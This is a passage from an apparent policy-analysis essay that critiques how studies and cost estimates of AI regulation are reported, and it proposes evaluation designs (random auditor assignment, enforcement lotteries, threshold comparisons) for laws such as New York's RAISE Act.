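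News coverage of GovAI's study of late model releases in Europe made similar changes. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute wrote that data protection rules were "stalling AI adoption" and had left 11 percent of releases delayed or blocked. But the study measured when models were released, not how many people used AI, and it attributed some of the delays to other causes. It also described its attributions to regulation as tentative, and the article leaves that word out. The journalist was not solely responsible for the lost uncertainty, since the article quotes one of the researchers, John Lidiard, stating without that qualification that European regulation had led companies to delay releases.

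In a headline for another outlet, Figueiredo wrote that the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, was not to blame. GovAI had found "no strong evidence" that the Act caused delays, but in the period it studied, nobody could yet enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Figueiredo warns in the article that enforcement could change this, but someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that the Act was harmless. Neither headline mentioned GovAI's suggestion that American national security restrictions may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is.

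Opponents of regulation had already made the opposite claim. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, wrote that the AI Act was "already dissuading" leading developers from launching in Europe. The paper appeared in June 2025, two months before the Act's duties for those developers began. Companies might have been responding early, but GovAI's later search found no strong evidence that they were.

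### How an assumption became a projection

Groups that want Congress to override, or preempt, state AI laws often cite estimates of what those laws will cost. One such estimate comes from the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, which calculated that strict AI rules could cost the state $38 billion a year. The calculation assumed that the rules would reduce productivity by 1 percent.

The Common Sense Institute (2025), a research group that studies Colorado's economy, applied the same 1 percent decline in productivity to SB 205, a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems that had not yet taken effect. It acknowledged that the Florida figure was "based solely on an empirical assumption". Three months later Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reported that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" from the law. They applied that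 decline to the whole country and estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. They had presented the Florida assumption as a forecast for Colorado and based a national estimate on it, although nobody had measured the effect of any AI law on productivity.

The Common Sense Institute also modeled the effect on Colorado's AI developers and technology sector, with very different results depending on what it assumed.

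| Assumption | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital investment falls 17 percent short | 328 | $61 million |
| Venture capital investment falls 39.6 percent short | 764 | $143 million |
| The whole technology sector contributes 40 percent less to growth | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |

The first two percentages come from a study of investment in European technology companies after the GDPR. The third row applies the larger one to the growth of an entire sector, which the study did not measure. The Colorado Sun opinion article *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) warned that "by one estimate" the law put 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion at risk. Those figures match the third row, where job losses are about 40 times those in the second row.

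CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, produced a larger number by choosing an extreme counterfactual. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue, based on a forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent. CCIA credits all of that growth to preemption, which implies that AI would add nothing to the economy if state laws remained, even though CCIA argues only that state laws would slow the adoption of AI.

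CCIA estimated the other $39 billion, savings on government contracts, by assuming that preemption would increase AI adoption by 20 percent. If preemption were also responsible for 20 percent of the GDP gain, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion, though that figure would still rest on an assumption, if a less extreme one. State laws may well be costly, since complying with many different rules takes time and money, but these calculations don't show how costly.

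### Low grades as a case for regulation

Supporters of mandatory rules often cite companies' poor safety records. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. When the previous edition came out, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complaining that companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards". Two months later the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation.

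The grades are reasonable evidence that companies fall short of what the reviewers consider adequate. The case for a law also requires evidence that the law would improve matters, which the grades can't provide. After New York required bias audits of hiring software, researchers found them at only 18 of 391 employers. Low grades also don't show that voluntary pledges failed, because the companies might have done even less without them.

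The institute chose the reviewers, including Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, which campaigns for AI rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers are deeply worried about advanced AI. But the companies control much of the evidence, and four of the nine did not answer the institute's survey. Those four received the lowest scores, averaging 0.6 on a scale where a C is 2.0, compared with 1.8 for the companies that replied. As with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, some of this gap may reflect missing information rather than worse practices.

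### Do the usual remedies work?

Preregistration means publishing a plan for a study before seeing the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. This suggests that registration made it harder to pick a favorable outcome after seeing the results. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so the drop could have other causes, such as improvements in ordinary care that left new treatments less to add.

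Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined nearly 16,000 statistical tests from economics experiments and found that registration alone did little to reduce the suspicious surplus of barely significant results, while a detailed analysis plan did reduce it. A plan also helps readers spot later changes. Because Herby and colleagues had published one, readers can tell that they added their rule against timing studies afterwards. But a plan can't stop a newspaper from reporting a figure without the comparison behind it.

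In a many-analyst study, several teams answer the same question with the same data. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Publishing all the answers together makes it harder to present one of them as the only possible result, but it can't correct a flaw in the shared data.

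Such studies can also test whether researchers' beliefs influence their results. When 73 teams studied whether immigration reduces support for social programs, their estimates differed widely. George Borjas and Nate Breznau later found that teams more favorable to immigration tended to report more favorable effects. This partly supports those who were suspicious of the lockdown researchers' views, but a tendency across teams doesn't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

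Adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together, works best when they disagree about something they can measure. Daniel Kahneman had found that happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. They reanalyzed the data together, with Barbara Mellers mediating, and agreed in 2023 that the leveling off occurs only among the least happy people.

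A similar attempt on AI risk had much less success. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on weeks of discussion between skeptics and people worried about AI. By the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 percent, and the typical skeptic at about 0.1 percent. Much of their disagreement was about the distant future, so no evidence available soon could settle it.

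Disclosing interests takes little effort, but experiments have had mixed results on whether it changes how people judge research. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found in 2012 that doctors trusted descriptions of drug trials less when told that industry had funded the trials, even rigorous ones. But when Leslie John and colleagues ran a randomized trial at a medical journal, reviewers who were told about authors' financial interests rated the papers about the same as reviewers who were not. Disclosure also doesn't reveal what is wrong with an estimate. CFO Dive, reporting the $600 billion figure, told readers that CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. Readers could have guessed the likely direction of any bias from that, but they would have needed the calculation to see that it counted all of AI's growth as a benefit of preemption.

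Independent access to data can change the conclusion. Governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu partly because they expected it to keep people out of hospital. After a long campaign, outside researchers obtained the manufacturer's full trial reports. In 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and they found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions.

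Access on a company's terms is less reliable. Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook during the 2020 American election. In one, replacing the usual feed with a chronological one did not detectably change users' political attitudes. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission". In 2024 other researchers showed that, during the experiment, Meta had made emergency changes to the usual feed to limit misinformation. The comparison group therefore did not see Facebook's normal feed, so the result may not apply to ordinary times.

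## What should be arranged before a rule takes effect?

Before a rule takes effect, legislators can prevent many disputes about its effects by deciding who it will apply to first and which records companies must keep. Evaluators can rarely make up for a missing comparison group or baseline afterward. New York could still make some of these arrangements for its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

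### Auditors the company doesn't choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that could cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly selected about half of 473 plants and randomly assigned each one an auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, and engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of their readings without warning. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more.

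The colleges also took readings at some of the plants still under the old system. For one air pollutant, auditors at those plants reported 7 percent of readings over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent over it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain all of the improvement. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

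Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat readings or the higher fee. The fall in pollution probably also depended on the regulator's willingness to punish the worst offenders, for example by ordering a plant's electricity cut off.

Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers can't have a financial interest in their auditor or make payment depend on the result. But developers still choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to report favorably. The Gujarat experiment was designed to remove that incentive. Illinois will already charge developers a fee to cover the state's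 own costs, so legislators could fund the audits the same way and have the state assign auditors at random. This would be difficult at first because few firms are likely to have the expertise, and some of those may already work for the developers.

Repeat checks would carry over only partly to AI audits. A second auditor can rerun a test on a saved copy of a model or recount the entries in a log. However, the Illinois law requires "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, as DLA Piper (2026) reports, and much of a framework consists of judgments. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, so a disagreement wouldn't show that one had lied.

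If an agency uses a lottery to choose which companies to audit, an evaluator can estimate the effect of an audit by comparing the audited companies with the rest. That comparison misses any improvement at companies that behave better only because they might be chosen. To measure that, the agency could vary the odds, for example by telling half the companies they have a 50 percent chance of an audit and the other half a 5 percent chance.

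### Choosing who starts first

Regulators can also use a lottery to decide when a rule begins to apply to each company. New York City could have started enforcing Local Law 144 against a random 200 of 400 employers and waited a year to enforce it against the rest. If 5 percent of the later group posted a bias audit, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase to about 13 percent in the earlier group.

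The comparison assumes that the later group doesn't respond early. Some employers would prepare before their own date, and a software vendor that serves both groups might fix its tool for everyone, so the study would tend to underestimate the effect. The study would also end when the second group started, so it could measure only a first-year effect. Critics could object that job applicants at half the employers would go unprotected for a year, but that objection is weaker when an agency doesn't have enough staff to inspect everyone at once.

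There are too few frontier developers for this approach. If four of eight developers started a year early, the study would have the same 80 percent chance of detecting the law's effect only if that effect were about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the developers' outcomes. If that standard deviation were 20 points on a 100-point disclosure scale, the law would have to raise scores by about 47 points. The four early starters would also bear costs that their direct competitors didn't.

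### Either side of a threshold

Many AI rules apply only above a numerical threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and apply their heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

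Regression discontinuity uses such a line to create a comparison:

effect at the threshold = average outcome just above it − average outcome just below it

Suppose a rule applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and developers disclose 52 safety items about models slightly above that threshold and 40 about models slightly below it. The models are almost the same size, so the rule is the most likely explanation for the difference of 12. This holds only if developers didn't choose which side of the threshold to be on and nothing else changes there. The estimate applies only to models near the threshold, and the effect on the largest models could be quite different.

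Developers decide how much computing to use, so they can choose which side of a computing threshold their models fall on. If some use slightly less to avoid the rule, models will cluster just below the threshold, which economists call bunching. An evaluator can use the rest of the distribution to estimate how many models would be in that range without the rule. If the estimate is 7 and the actual count is 12, the rule probably led developers to keep about 5 models below the threshold. This assumes that the distribution would be smooth without the rule, but developers may favor a round number like 10²⁵ operations for other reasons.

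The Gujarat data show how bunching can mislead. Where plants chose their own auditors, the auditors placed 73 percent of readings for the air pollutant between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range. The bunching came from the numbers the auditors wrote down, not from plants keeping their pollution just under the limit. A cluster of reported computing figures could similarly come from accounting. The RAISE Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but a developer may still have some freedom to decide which computing belongs to which model.

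Neither method is likely to work with so few models. Suppose developers have released 40 models that used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Only four or five of them would be within 25 percent of the EU's line. An evaluator could include models further from the line, but a model that used ten times as much computation differs in many other ways.

Evaluators may not know which side of the line a model is on. The reports that the RAISE Act requires on new models don't have to state how much computing the developer used, so outsiders may have to estimate it. If an estimate is double the true figure, a model that used 6 × 10²⁵ operations appears above the American line, and enough such errors would hide any jump in outcomes at that line. Even a confirmed figure below the line isn't evidence that a developer was avoiding the law, since better algorithms can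 reduce the computing a developer needs.

Revenue is harder to manipulate than computing because accountants check it. But few companies with revenue close to $500 million are likely to train frontier models, and a fast-growing developer could go from well below that threshold to well above it in a year. Legislators could at least make the computing threshold more useful by requiring developers to report confidentially, using one standard method, the computing used to train every model above a tenth of that threshold.

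### Forecasts recorded before the vote

Before legislators vote on a bill, an agency could ask forecasters how many safety items developers will disclose if it passes and how many if it fails. The difference between the two forecasts can be a badly wrong estimate of the bill's effect, even if the forecasters are perfect.

Suppose there is an even chance of an AI scandal before the vote. The bill has an 80 percent chance of passing after a scandal and a 20 percent chance otherwise. A scandal also leads developers to disclose 60 items instead of 40, and the law adds only 2. If the bill passes, there is therefore an 80 percent chance that a scandal has happened, and if it fails, a 20 percent chance:

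forecast if the bill passes = 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 42 = 58

forecast if the bill fails = 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44

The difference is 14 items, seven times the law's effect. The forecasts are correct, but most of the gap exists because a scandal is more likely to have happened if the bill passes.

The agency could ask for separate forecasts with and without a scandal, and the difference would be 2 in each case. That works only for influences that someone thinks to list. If a lottery will decide which companies start first, forecasters can instead predict the gap between early and late starters, which measures an effect because the companies are assigned at random. Even an ordinary forecast is worth recording, because it makes it harder for supporters or critics to claim later that they expected the result all along.

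### What managers say they would do

Researchers can run an experiment on a rule that doesn't exist yet by describing it to some people and not to others. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) did this in August 2019 with 1,245 American managers in health care, transport and retail. One group read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a general AI bill then before Congress. Other groups read about regulators in their own industry, existing laws such as liability for negligence, or California's new privacy law. A control group read about AI's risks with no mention of regulation.

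Managers who read about the general bill planned to use AI in 0.55 fewer business processes than the control group, a 16 percent reduction from the average of 3.4. They also planned to spend 3 percentage points more of their AI budget on developing strategy. The text on industry regulators had no significant effect on adoption.

Reading about existing laws reduced planned adoption by at least as much as reading about the new bill. Those laws already applied to every manager in the survey, including the control group, so the reminder must have caused the reduction, not the laws themselves. Part of the new bill's effect may also have been a reaction to reading about regulation just before answering, and that reaction could fade within days.

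Stated intentions are also weak evidence of what managers will do. The managers spent about seven minutes on the survey on average and had no money at stake, while a real decision would involve colleagues, lawyers and competitors. They worked for companies that might use AI, so we can learn little from their answers about the companies that build frontier models. An agency could make such a survey more informative by checking what the same managers had done a year after a rule takes effect.

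### A plan for New York's RAISE Act

Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new frontier models and register with a new state office. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened in November.

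The main difficulty is finding a comparison. New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold as California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the same computing threshold. The same developers are therefore already under a very similar law. Comparing states wouldn't help if developers treat the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) predicts.

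An evaluator can still ask what the RAISE Act adds to SB 53. SB 53 already imposes most of the same duties, so those should change little in January. The clearest difference is that the RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days. But reportable incidents should be very rare, since most of the definition involves death, injury or enormous damage. The plan below therefore uses the more common internal reviews in which a developer decides whether an incident is reportable.

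| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the RAISE Act make developers already under SB 53 assess AI incidents faster? |
| Main outcome | Days from the first internal alert to a decision on whether the incident is reportable |
| Second outcome | Share of decisions that an independent reviewer considers correct |
| Baseline | Dated alerts and decisions from 2026, and every version of each developer's incident procedures |
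| Comparison | Days the same developers take to decide whether an ordinary data breach is reportable |
| Start date | January 1, 2027, with a check for earlier responses |
| Period | 2026 compared with 2027 and 2028 |

Suppose the average AI incident review falls from 11 days to 4, and the average data breach review falls from 8 to 6. The estimated effect is (4 − 11) − (6 − 8) = −5, so developers decide 5 days sooner. SB 53 applies throughout, so its effect cancels out unless that effect changes, for example because California starts prosecuting developers in 2027. The Illinois law also has a 72-hour deadline and takes effect on the same day, so the estimate may include its effect too.

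The comparison with data breaches assumes that both kinds of review would have sped up equally without the rule. If the same staff handle both and become faster at everything, the estimate will be too small. If they neglect data breaches to meet the new deadline, it will be too large.

The baseline may already reflect some of the New York law's effect. Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so developers have known that New York's law was coming for as long as they have been under California's. Old versions of their incident procedures would show when each developer first adopted a 72-hour deadline. If several did so during 2026, the evaluator should measure the change from that point.

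New York should ask for these records now. The act requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't mention internal alerts, which companies may delete. Registration gives the office a contact at each large developer, so before the law takes effect it can ask developers to preserve their 2026 logs. Outsiders couldn't do the evaluation alone, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office's annual reports, which start in 2028, will contain only anonymized totals. But the office can share incident reports with other government bodies, which might include the new $55 million AI research center at SUNY Binghamton, a state university.

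If eight developers register, and the estimated change differs between them with a standard deviation of 4 days, the smallest effect that the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting is:

(2.36 + 0.90) × 4 ÷ √8 = 4.6 days

The first two numbers are larger than the usual 1.96 and 0.84 because there are only eight developers. The calculation leaves out anything that affects AI incident reviews at every developer at once, such as a widely reported hack in 2027, so the real uncertainty is greater.

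The state could vary how it enforces the law, even though it can't vary who the law covers. Each quarter, the office could choose half the developers by lot and warn them that it will compare their published safety claims with internal records and penalize false claims. Independent researchers would make the same comparison at the other developers, without penalties. Over two years, eight developers would provide 64 quarterly results. If the share of unsupported claims has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the study could detect a reduction of about 7 points. The measured difference would be smaller if developers kept up their improvements in quarters when they weren't chosen. The office might need new legal authority, because the act lets it add reporting requirements but doesn't expressly mention inspections.

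The office should publish in advance what would count as failure. Suppose it decides that the shorter deadline is worthwhile only if reviews become at least 5 days faster. If the estimated effect is zero, the 95 percent interval runs from 3.3 days slower to 3.3 days faster, which excludes a 5-day improvement and counts against the deadline. If the estimate is 3 days faster, the interval includes both zero and 5, so the result would be inconclusive. The result would also count against the law if reviews became faster but reviewers found that more of the decisions were wrong.

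A finding of no effect would be much weaker evidence against New York's RAISE Act if developers had already sped up in 2026 because they knew the law was coming. It also wouldn't show that the law is useless, because the law would keep most of the same duties in force if California repealed SB 53. A study done while both laws apply can't measure that benefit.
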